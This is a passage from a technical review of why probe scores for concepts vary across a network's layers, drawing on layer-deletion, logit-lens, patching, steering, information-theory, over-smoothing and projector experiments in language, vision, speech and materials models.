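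The first layer is therefore essential, even though concept probes often score low there. Lad and colleagues suggest that it acts as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP can use only the current token. The later layers were trained on the first layer's output, so removing that layer gives them unfamiliar vectors.

The tabular transformers that Rezaei Balef and colleagues studied fit this explanation. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, but two models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, were less sensitive. Both process the table extensively before it reaches the first of these layers, so less processing remains for that layer. The last layer also mattered less in tabular models than in language models.

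### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combined the deletion results with other measurements and proposed that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Position | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | first layers | combines the pieces of words and names | attention goes mainly to nearby tokens, and deletion is very harmful |
| Feature engineering | rest of the first half | builds features from the context | probe accuracy rises, with little progress towards the next token |
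| Prediction ensembling | from about the midpoint | turns features into candidates for the next token | neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, peaking about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | last layers | removes features that are no longer needed | neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens are most common, and MLP outputs are largest |

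Lad and colleagues classified neurons by their effect on output tokens and did not test whether those neurons erase concepts. A neuron can make "Paris" less likely as the next word without removing the information that the text is about France. If the last layers do remove old features, that would explain why concepts are harder to read there.

The name of the last stage is also only partly accurate, because in some Pythia models the next-token probabilities become less concentrated in the final layers. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. Their averages over many tokens could also hide different patterns for different kinds of word.

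### Reading the next word from a middle layer

A language model's last step normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

*PatchLens* (2026) describes the result as the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. This amounts to deleting all the later layers. Lad and colleagues used the lens to track the KL divergence between each layer's prediction and the final output. The divergence changed little in the first half of the network, then fell quickly.

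A layer that scores poorly under the logit lens may still contain information about the next word, represented along directions that $W_U$ doesn't read. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

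Their tuned lens adds a small correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's directions into those the last step uses, and $b_\ell$ can replace what the missing layers add on average. Training adjusts both to bring the result close to the model's final probabilities, while the model stays frozen. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

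*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four language models. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, such as "the", compared with about a third at the output. About 80% of these early predictions had changed by the final layer.

Gupta and colleagues describe this as the model guessing first and refining later, but the lens could produce part of the pattern by itself. A lens trained to match the final output will rank frequent tokens highly when its input contains little useful information, even if the model doesn't represent "the" as a candidate.

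The lenses support the idea that the last layers shift towards predicting the next word. A commenter in the forum thread *interpreting gpt* suggested that the model has to trade off preserving the current token against producing the next one. For example, the final vector at the word "bank" has to help predict the next word, and the meaning of "bank" matters only as far as it helps with that prediction. Belrose and colleagues also found that the way activations vary together often changes sharply at the final layer. This fits a late fall in concept scores, but neither lens measures whether concepts become harder to decode.

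### How much the later layers contribute

Recent studies often conclude that language models make poor use of their later layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

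They also skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the later layers' contributions relatively little, yet it affected next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Skipping such a layer only for the first part of a text hardly affected the rest of the text, except for a few layers near the top.

The second half of the layers seems to work mainly on the token the model is about to produce, while the first half produces information that later tokens also use. This could help explain why general concepts are often easiest to read near the middle. However, the main experiments used only ten maths problems and recorded each skipped layer's largest effect, which is a poor guide to its typical effect.

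The point where the later layers take over depends heavily on how it is measured. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured it in three ways in the Qwen2.5 models. The first measure is the depth where layers switch from partly cancelling the existing vector to reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens. One is the depth where the lens output's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other is the depth where the lens's top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final ones. The table gives relative depths for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

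| Model size | Layers | Switch to reinforcement | KL divergence halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues call the layers after the switch ineffective because they don't build new features. But in the three larger models, the logit lens doesn't come close to the final prediction until roughly the last tenth of the network. The layers in between must matter for the output, even if they only convert existing information into a form that $W_U$ can decode. The KL measure is also unstable across tasks. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it put the transition at layer 20 on one task, 24 on another and 1 on GSM8K.

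#### Choosing an answer or writing one

The apparent importance of the later layers also depends on the task. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When the models only assigned probabilities to given answers, as in a multiple-choice test, removing the earliest layers did the most harm to performance. When the models wrote out a solution, removing middle or late layers also caused large drops in performance.

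In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 (the last layer) lowered accuracy on GSM8K, in some cases by 0.5 or more. Removing certain single attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) from layer 35 lowered it by about 0.6. A model's last layer can therefore be essential for reasoning even if it scores poorly on concept probes.

Pruning studies, which remove layers to reduce the compute a model needs, show the same difference between tasks. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), models often keep over 80% of their accuracy on classification tasks after losing 20 to 25% of their layers, but these results don't consistently extend to tasks that require written reasoning.

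One likely reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose deleting a layer leaves 95% of next-token predictions unchanged. If changes were independent, the chance that the model writes the same 100-token solution would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. Many changes would only replace one good wording with another, but a single wrong digit can make the final answer wrong.

Protein models only partly fit the pattern of an influential first half and a less influential second half. In the largest model tested in *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. But ESM-2 and other models that don't generate proteins one amino acid at a time also had a group of early layers with little effect. As in Llama, a small effect on other layers doesn't rule out a large effect on the output.

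### Patching activations from another input

Deletion removes everything a layer does, so it can't show which information mattered; patching is more specific. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used patching on a 12-layer vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network divides an image into squares and keeps one vector per square, and a CLS token, which it uses to produce the answer.

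1. Make two images that differ in one respect, for example one with shapes A and B and one with only A. The network answers 2 and 1.
2. Run both images and save their activations at layer $\ell$.
3. Run the one-shape image again, but at layer $\ell$ replace the vector of one square with the saved vector from the two-shape image.
4. Let the remaining layers run normally and measure how far the output moves from 1 towards 2.
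5. Repeat for every layer, and then for the CLS token.

In the early layers, inserting B's vector changed the answer from 1 to 2, as if the shape had been added to the picture. In the middle layers, replacing A's vector with A's vector from the two-shape image also changed the answer to 2. This was more surprising because A was present in both images, so the vector must have contained some information about the total count.

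A linear probe's accuracy on the shapes' vectors was still modest in the middle layers and passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching those vectors no longer had any effect. For the CLS token, the probe passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching changed the answer only in the final layers. Relying on probe accuracy would therefore give the wrong layer for both kinds of token.

The design of the network explains part of this. The answer comes from the CLS token alone, so the shapes' vectors can't affect it after the last attention step, however well they predict the count. In the middle layers, a patched CLS token still receives information from the squares, which contain the original number of shapes, and this information can overwrite the patch. So the lack of an effect there doesn't mean that the network never uses the count in the CLS token.

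The transferred count was also imprecise. In one test, the source image had three shapes and the other had one. Patching the remaining shape's vector raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The probe was only modestly accurate in the middle layers, so both methods indicate that the information is there but incomplete.

Gupta and colleagues used patching to check a result from the tuned lens. They took a vector from Pythia-6.9B while it classified a text's sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, but when they patched a later one, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came near the layer where the lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, which is good evidence that the transition seen with the lens is real.

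Interventions can also correct misleading conclusions about what a model represents. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* found that prompts about the same physical mechanism had similar activations in a Gemma model. Numerical comparison explained this grouping equally well, so the similarity was poor evidence that the model represented physics. However, changing selected activations shifted the answers in the intended direction in all 12 matched cases.

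### Steering at each layer

Steering tests whether a concept's direction can change the output. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared steering with probing at every layer of three models that accept text, audio and images.

1. At layer $\ell$, average the activations for joyful examples and subtract the average for neutral ones.
2. Remove the two directions in which the layer's activations vary most, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $v_\ell$.
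3. While the model writes, replace the layer's vector $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha \lVert h_\ell \rVert v_\ell$. With $\alpha = 0.12$, the added vector is 12% as long as the original one.
4. Have a separate classifier estimate how joyful the text is, and compare it with text from the unmodified model.
5. Repeat with a random direction of the same length.

They did the same for anger and sadness. The table lists the layers, counted from 0, with the highest probe accuracy and the largest steering effect.

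| Model | Layers | Best for probing | Best for steering | Correlation between the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

The peaks for probing and steering are 7 to 10 layers apart in all three models. In Qwen, probe accuracy rises to the last layer, while steering has almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three. A concept can therefore score clearly lower in the late layers when measured by steering but not when measured by probing.

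Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count either a gap of at least five layers or a correlation below 0.30 as evidence of a mismatch. The gap met its threshold, but the correlation was not below 0.30, so the two curves are still related. The probe was also unusual because it was trained to recognize emotions in audio or images and then tested on text. An ordinary text probe might peak at a different layer.

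The main result, that steering in the middle is 26 times as strong as steering at the best probing layer, comes from steering four middle layers together but only one layer in the other case. Steering Qwen's layer 18 alone raised the probability of joy by 0.15, about seven times the 0.02 increase from steering layer 27. Even this ratio is unreliable, because a random direction raised the probability at least as much as steering layer 27 did, and the 95% interval for layer 18 just included zero.

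Wang and colleagues also argue that steering works best between 48% and 74% of the network's depth in every architecture. They tested only three models, which is few for that conclusion. Steering one of them, MiniCPM-o, at four layers together had no clear effect, so that model's apparent best layer is doubtful.

The paper uses the logit lens to explain the weak effect near the output. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion ranks around 10,000th in the vocabulary until layer 22 and jumps to the top at layer 23, so steering after that point may come too late to change the choice. But a vector added at the last layer still changes the token scores directly through $W_U$. The effect may also be weak because the direction, which is computed from averages over input examples, describes joyful inputs better than the next word of a joyful reply.

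#### When the peaks coincide

In speech models, the best layer for probing is sometimes close to the best layer for steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy for speaker attributes with the benefit from steering. For age in HuBERT, probe accuracy peaked at layer 13 and the benefit from steering at layer 12, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.64. For sex or gender in the speech recogniser Whisper, the peaks were at layers 9 and 23, and the correlation was essentially zero.

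Sometimes probe accuracy has no peak to compare with the layer where the causal effect is strongest. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on all the activations was 100% accurate at each of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but the causal effect was concentrated around layer 5.

A perfectly decodable concept can also have no measurable effect on a model's answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a model along a direction that distinguished true from false with 100% accuracy. The share of truthful answers stayed between 21.4 and 22.6% as the steering strength increased eightfold. The largest steering vector was 8.6% as long as a typical activation vector, compared with 12% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so stronger steering might have had an effect.

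### Compensation and unnatural activations

Later layers can hide the effect of an intervention. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a single layer changed the concept's probe score at that layer, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When a range of layers was steered, the change lasted through to the output. Single-layer steering alone would have suggested that the concept didn't matter.

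Rezaei Balef and colleagues looked for such self-repair by skipping a layer and then reading a prediction from every layer after it. Accuracy often fell right after the skipped layer, which showed that the layer wasn't redundant, and then recovered over the following layers. A small effect at the output therefore doesn't prove that a layer normally does nothing. When the first layer was skipped, however, the later layers couldn't make up for its loss.

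Steering can also fail because it changes only one direction. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), steering along a probe's direction for a grammatical relation did not change the model's behaviour at any strength tested. Replacing the whole vector with one from another sentence had an effect whose size depended on the layer. The model may use information that the probe's direction misses, but the replacement also changes everything else that differs between the two sentences.

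Other interventions exaggerate a layer's importance by giving the rest of the network inputs unlike those it received in training. Suppose a layer adds about 5 to some unit for every input, and that amount differs by 0.1 depending on whether a concept is present. Deleting the layer removes both the difference and the constant 5, which later layers may rely on. Replacing the layer's output with its average would remove only the difference. Lad and colleagues deleted layers, so part of the damage from deleting the first layer could come from losing such a constant.

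Strong steering can cause the same problem. MacMillan and Ouellette changed the tropical-cyclone feature in layer 8 of the weather model GraphCast at each step of a ten-day forecast. Increasing the feature's activity by 5 or 10% strengthened Hurricane Ida and reducing it weakened the storm, while winds and pressures remained physically plausible. A 50% increase produced a runaway storm that no real atmosphere could sustain. The results of the smaller changes are good evidence that the forecast depends on the feature. But MacMillan and Ouellette caution that the plausible winds may partly reflect self-repair by later layers, so the winds don't prove that the feature represents how a hurricane works.

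## Theory of what each layer can add or lose

Each layer of a network computes its activations from those of the layer before it, so a later layer can't contain any information about the input that the earlier one lacked. Probe scores can still rise with depth, and often do, because a probe can use only part of the information in a layer.

### Information and usable information

Let $y$ be a concept, $x$ the activations of one layer and $z$ those of a later layer. The mutual information $I(x;y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $x$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$. If the network computes $z$ from $x$ alone, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

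$$I(x;y) \ge I(z;y).$$

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the same for accuracy with two classes. An ideal classifier, which knows the true probability of each label, never makes fewer mistakes on $z$ than on $x$.

Real probes aren't ideal, partly because of their form. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

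$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\bigr].$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label given $X$, and $\varnothing$ means no input. Usable information is the number of bits by which access to $X$ lowers the best permitted predictor's average log loss. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this equals the mutual information. For linear regression with a fixed error variance, it is proportional to $R^2$.

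Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. With unlimited training data, a probe on layer 1 that could include layers 2 to 5 as its first steps would do at least as well as a linear probe on layer 5. A rise in probe scores across layers therefore depends on the probe's limits as well as the network's computation.

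A shortage of labelled examples has a similar effect. Turgeman and Tirer analyse a classifier that estimates the centre of each of two classes from $N$ examples per class and assigns new inputs to the nearer centre. With $d$ activations, its error rate is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{2SN} + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $\sqrt S$ is half the distance between the true centres in standard deviations. Suppose the centres are four standard deviations apart, so $S = 4$. With 2,000 activations and 10 examples per class, the error is about 35%. If a layer reduces the 2,000 activations to 100 without moving the centres closer together, the error falls to 10%. With 1,000 examples per class, the same reduction only lowers it from 3.7% to 2.3%. A layer can thus raise a probe's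 score just by removing irrelevant variation, and this benefit shrinks as the number of labels grows.

### A worked example with two bits

A very small network shows how a score can rise and then fall. Its input is two bits, $A$ and $B$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The hidden layer holds $A$, $B$ and their AND, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The output is their OR, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1. The concept is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1.

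| Layer | Best linear accuracy for XOR | Mutual information (bits) | Information usable by a linear probe (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input: $A$, $B$ | 75% | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden: $A$, $B$, $A$ AND $B$ | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Output: $A$ OR $B$ | 75% | 0.31 | 0.31 |

At the input, the two bits fully determine XOR, but the network hasn't computed it yet. No straight line separates the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1), so a linear probe gets at most three of the four right. The hidden layer adds no information, but it makes XOR readable as a weighted sum:

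$$A \text{ XOR } B = A + B - 2\,(A \text{ AND } B).$$

The output layer then discards information. The inputs (0,1) and (1,1) both give an output of 1, although their XORs differ, so no probe on the output, linear or nonlinear, can exceed 75%. Linear probes are equally accurate on the first and last layers, but a nonlinear probe on the input would reach 100% because the input still contains the information needed to compute XOR.

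The last column also shows that a linear rule can beat chance even when there is no linearly usable information. Neither bit alone changes the odds of XOR, so a linear probe that minimises its average log loss gives XOR a probability of 50% for every input and saves no bits. A different linear rule would be right three times out of four, but a probe fitted in this usual way would score close to 50% on the input, making the early dip look deeper than the late one.

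### How much language models discard

Language models may lose very little information in the strict sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proves that in a decoder with smooth activation functions and randomly initialised weights, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same last-token vector, even after training. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in several models and found no identical vectors.

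They also reconstructed prompts from the vectors of all the tokens at a given layer. Their method works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until one produces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 small, taking 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly, at 27.5 seconds per token.

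If a concept depends only on the text, the last layer of such a model still determines it. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that missing information isn't the reason a probe fails. For a probe that reads the full vectors at full precision, a drop in accuracy in the late layers would then mean that the concept has become harder to read.

But this is a weak guarantee. A network that predicts the energy of a crystal might give every crystal in a database a slightly different energy. That number would identify the crystal and everything known about it, yet no ordinary probe could work out the crystal's density from the energy's last decimal places. Spiridonov and colleagues avoid this problem when calculating exact information by adding noise to the activations, so tiny differences no longer count.

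### How far information travels in a graph network

The data-processing inequality applies to a whole layer, including everything that later layers use. A single atom's vector can still gain information, because message passing brings in the vectors of its neighbours and uses the distances to them again at every layer.

Each layer lets an atom's vector reflect atoms one connection, or hop, further away, so after $k$ layers it can reflect atoms at most $k$ hops away. When the network connects all atoms within a cutoff distance, those atoms can be no further away than the sum of the layers' cutoffs. *Ab Initio Accuracy Beyond the Cutoff* (2026) uses this argument for a network with three layers that have 5-ångström cutoffs and one that has an 8-ångström cutoff, which gives 3 × 5 + 8 = 23 ångströms.

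The number of atoms within reach grows with the cube of the distance. *Learning Local Equivariant Representations for Large-Scale Atomistic Dynamics* (2022) describes a typical network with six layers and a cutoff of 6 ångströms, which gives it a reach of 36 ångströms. In the paper's example, 20,834 atoms are within that distance. At the same density, the network reaches about 96 atoms after one layer, 770 after two and 2,600 after three. Each atom's vector stays the same length throughout, so it can't describe all of them in equal detail.

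The real reach is often shorter. *Long-Range Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Defect Energetics in SrTiO3* (2026) notes that information needs an unbroken chain of neighbours. In a row of atoms 3 ångströms apart, a cutoff of 5 ångströms connects only adjacent atoms, so two layers cover 6 ångströms instead of the nominal 10. A gap of more than 5 ångströms would block the information. The influence of distant atoms also fades as the number of layers grows, according to *Benchmarking short-range machine learning potentials for atomistic simulations of metal/electrolyte interfaces* (2026).

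Networks with a vector for the whole material are an exception. Two examples are MEGNet and the network for crystals and molecules in *DenseGNN* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In both, the shared vector connects even distant atoms within two blocks.

Limited reach explains low early scores for concepts about one atom's wider surroundings, such as whether a defect lies three hops away. It explains much less about low scores for properties of the whole crystal when the probe uses an average over all atoms. After one layer, that average already includes information about every atom's immediate neighbourhood, which is enough for a good estimate of density.

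### Over-smoothing

Message passing can also make the atoms in a graph too similar, an effect called over-smoothing. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Residual connections provably mitigate oversmoothing in graph neural networks*, measure how different the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of a graph's nodes still are with

$$\mu = \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i - \bar x \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2},$$

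where $\bar x$ is their average. If all the vectors are the same, $\mu$ is 0.

In this example, three atoms in a row, A–B–C, have one activation each, starting at 12, 0 and 0. In the simplest version, each layer replaces each atom's value with the average of that value and its direct neighbours' values. The fifth to seventh columns compare $\mu$ for this version and two versions with residual connections. The first residual version adds the average to the atom's current value. The second adds 80% of the average to 20% of the atom's original value.

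| Layer | A | B | C | $\mu$: averaging only | $\mu$: added to current value | $\mu$: 20% original value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

With averaging only, $\mu$ eventually falls by a factor of four per layer, and after four layers it is hard to tell that A was different. Adding the average to the current value only slows the collapse, but mixing in the original values stops it, and $\mu$ settles at about 0.19.

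The weights matter too. If each layer subtracted half of the neighbourhood average from the current value, the differences between atoms would grow relative to their mean. Chen and colleagues prove that for linear networks without residual connections, the rate of collapse depends only on the graph. With residual connections from one layer to the next, it also depends on the weights. For normally distributed random weights the collapse is always slower, and for some other kinds of weights $\mu$ doesn't shrink exponentially. In *Residual Connections and Normalization Can Provably Prevent Oversmoothing in GNNs*, Scholkemper, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2024) show that connections back to the original inputs keep the vectors apart with high probability if the inputs differ. This result is also for linear networks with random weights, so it doesn't show what happens in trained nonlinear networks.

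#### Whether over-smoothing matters in practice

*Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) explains that over-smoothing is usually defined in the limit of infinitely many layers, and questions whether it is a real problem. But interatomic potentials often have only four or five layers.

In *The Oversmoothing Fallacy*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue that node vectors in deep networks become similar mainly because the weights and activation functions shrink them all towards zero, an effect that researchers have blamed on averaging between neighbours. They measured the similarity of node vectors in 128-layer networks, removing one component at a time. The vectors became similar almost as quickly without averaging, and averaging alone had a much weaker effect. With both residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, accuracy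 stayed stable in networks of up to 1,024 layers, although on many datasets it was still highest with only a few layers.

Shrinking and over-smoothing would affect a probe differently. Uniform shrinking leaves $\mu$ unchanged and loses no information, so it should no longer affect the probe once the researcher rescales the activations.

Du and colleagues take the more traditional view that over-smoothing limits the depth of most networks for materials. Their own network connects each block to all later ones, and they report that this allows deeper networks without losing accuracy. This doesn't show that over-smoothing was the problem, since direct connections also make a network easier to train. The evidence on both sides also comes mainly from comparing separate networks of different depths, whereas a depth profile compares the layers of one trained network.

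Over-smoothing is a particularly doubtful explanation when the probe uses an average over atoms. In the example above, the three values become nearly equal, but their average changes only from 4.0 to 3.4. If all atoms had the same number of neighbours, the average wouldn't change at all. The probe loses information about which atom is which, but the share of oxygen in a crystal, for example, could remain easy to read.

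### Narrowing towards the target

Another possible reason for a late fall is that the last layers keep mainly what the output needs. Suppose the last step predicts one number from the final vector $h$:

$$\hat y = w \cdot h + b.$$

Only the position of $h$ along the direction $w$ affects the prediction. If $h$ has two activations and $w = (1, 0)$, the second activation could represent density, the crystal's symmetry or nothing, and the prediction would be the same. Training on the prediction error therefore doesn't push the last layer to preserve any information in the second activation.

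Training doesn't directly reward a layer for removing information. Removal is more likely if the layers get narrower, as they do at the end of MEGNet. In a network with residual connections, information stays until a layer cancels it or other activations become large enough to obscure it. How much a network keeps also depends on its training target. ORB-v3 and UMA-S were trained to predict forces and stresses as well as energies, so they probably have to keep more information than a network that predicts only the energy.

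Narrowing is related to the information bottleneck, a theory that Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015. In this theory, a network learns to keep information about the label and discard the rest of the input. Spiridonov and colleagues review the evidence, which is mixed. An early experiment on small networks found a long phase of compression during training. Saxe and colleagues found no such phase with ReLU, while Gabrié and colleagues found that compression could occur with ReLU if part of the input was irrelevant to the task. The results also depend strongly on how researchers estimate mutual information, so the theory only weakly supports expecting a late fall in any particular network.

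### How much of its input each layer preserves

Spiridonov and colleagues published a more direct measurement in October 2026, the reconstruction test on nine image classifiers described earlier. They call the resulting $R^2$ recoverability and measure it on small patches of each layer's input. Recoverability generally fell with depth, but the amount of compression in a layer predicted it more consistently than depth did.

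For example, four layers of ResNet-50 have the same shape, but the variation in their inputs is spread over different numbers of directions. Effective compression compares the number of directions with the number of output channels.

| Layer in the second stage | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

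A layer's own trained weights had a smaller effect than these differences. The researchers replaced each layer's weights with random ones and kept its input the same. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less than random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the original nine plus four trained on smaller images), but the difference ranged only from −0.10 to +0.04. Most of the fall with depth therefore doesn't depend on the trained weights of the layer being measured. It could still depend on training, because each layer's input came from the trained layers before it.

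The researchers also copied single properties of the trained weights into the random ones. Making units activate as rarely as they do in the trained network lowered recoverability in all 13 cases. This makes sense, since a unit that outputs zero for many different patches can't distinguish between them. Copying the directions that the trained weights respond to raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 cases. Training seems to have opposing effects that partly cancel out.

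The last layer preserved more of its input in networks trained to recognise 10 classes than in networks trained on 100 classes, with scores of 0.98 and 0.75 for VGG16 and 0.93 and 0.49 for ResNet-18. Layers with random weights showed almost the same gap, so it must come from the inputs these layers received. The 10-class networks had probably discarded most of the variation before the last layer, leaving little for it to lose. High recoverability in a late layer may therefore be a result of earlier narrowing rather than evidence against it, since the score describes a single step and doesn't show how much of the original photograph survives.

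Recoverability is also closer to usable information than to mutual information. In narrow layers, larger nonlinear decoders could reconstruct more than linear ones, so the linear scores are lower bounds. Recoverability gives more weight to directions in which the input varies a lot. In calculations with simplified inputs, trained filters in two ResNet-18 layers preserved fewer bits than random filters but had higher recoverability when there was little noise.

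### Predictions that differ between the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the probe, remove the training or compare several concepts.

| Explanation for a low score | A stronger probe on the same layer | An untrained copy of the network | Concepts most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet computed | should score much higher | may also improve with depth, since random layers combine inputs too | those that depend on combinations of inputs |
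| Not yet within an atom's reach | helps only if it also reads other atoms | has the same limit | those about distant surroundings |
| Over-smoothing | helps little once the differences are smaller than the noise | may show a similar fall | differences between atoms, whatever the target |
| Narrowing towards the target | helps only if the information is still there in another form | should not show the fall | those least relevant to the target |

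In ELMo, the late fall in probe scores disappeared when the layers had random weights, which fits narrowing better than an effect of the architecture. The evidence from crystals is less clear. In ORB-v3 and UMA, density became harder to predict in the later layers, while formation energy stayed about as easy. Narrowing explains this difference, because formation energy is closely related to the energy that the networks learned to predict. Over-smoothing doesn't obviously explain it, because both probes used averages of the same atom vectors. However, random-weight ORB also predicted energy above hull worse from its last layer than from its encoder, so training can't be the cause of every late fall. Measuring $\mu$ at each layer would show whether the atom vectors in these networks become more alike.

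The band gap results are a problem for the narrowing explanation. Neither network had to predict the band gap, but its score didn't clearly fall in ORB-v3 and was highest at the final readout in UMA. The networks may use related information to predict the energy. But if every concept that stays readable counts as relevant to the target, no result could contradict the explanation. A fairer test would be to retrain the same network on a different target, after predicting which concepts should become harder to read.

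## Training experiments that move the best layer

If the last layers score lower because they are specialized for the training goal, training the same network for a different goal should change which layer scores highest. Researchers have tested this mainly on image and speech networks. The most useful experiments change only one part of the training.

### Cutting off the top of a vision network

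*Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) studied self-supervised image networks, which learn without human labels. One method for training them, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar vectors and copies of different photographs dissimilar ones. Self-supervised image networks usually end in a few extra layers called the projector, which researchers discard after training. A linear probe for the ImageNet classes can score up to 30 percentage points higher just before the projector than at its end.

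Bordes and colleagues also put a three-layer projector on a ResNet-50 that they trained with class labels. This time, the probe did better at the end of the projector than before it. The projector's input and each of its layers have the same number of activations, so differences in width can't explain either result.

Another experiment used images of 3D objects rendered under a coloured spotlight. A network was trained to predict how each object was rotated, and a linear probe for rotation had its lowest error at the last layer. For other properties, such as the spotlight's position, probe error was lowest three to five layers earlier. Width can't explain why error rose after that either, because the later layers had at least as many activations as the earlier ones.

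The most direct test kept SimCLR's loss and changed only which pictures counted as a pair.

- With two altered copies of the same photograph, the layer before the projector usually did better.
- With a photograph and one of its nearest neighbours, as judged by a network that had already been through training, the gap shrank on several tasks.
- With two photographs from the same ImageNet class, the end of the projector did much better on ImageNet.

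Changing the pairs was enough to reverse the order of the two layers. This is strong evidence that the training goal matters, although the comparison covers only two layers. The third version gives the network the same labels that the probe later predicts, so it shows what happens when the two tasks match perfectly.

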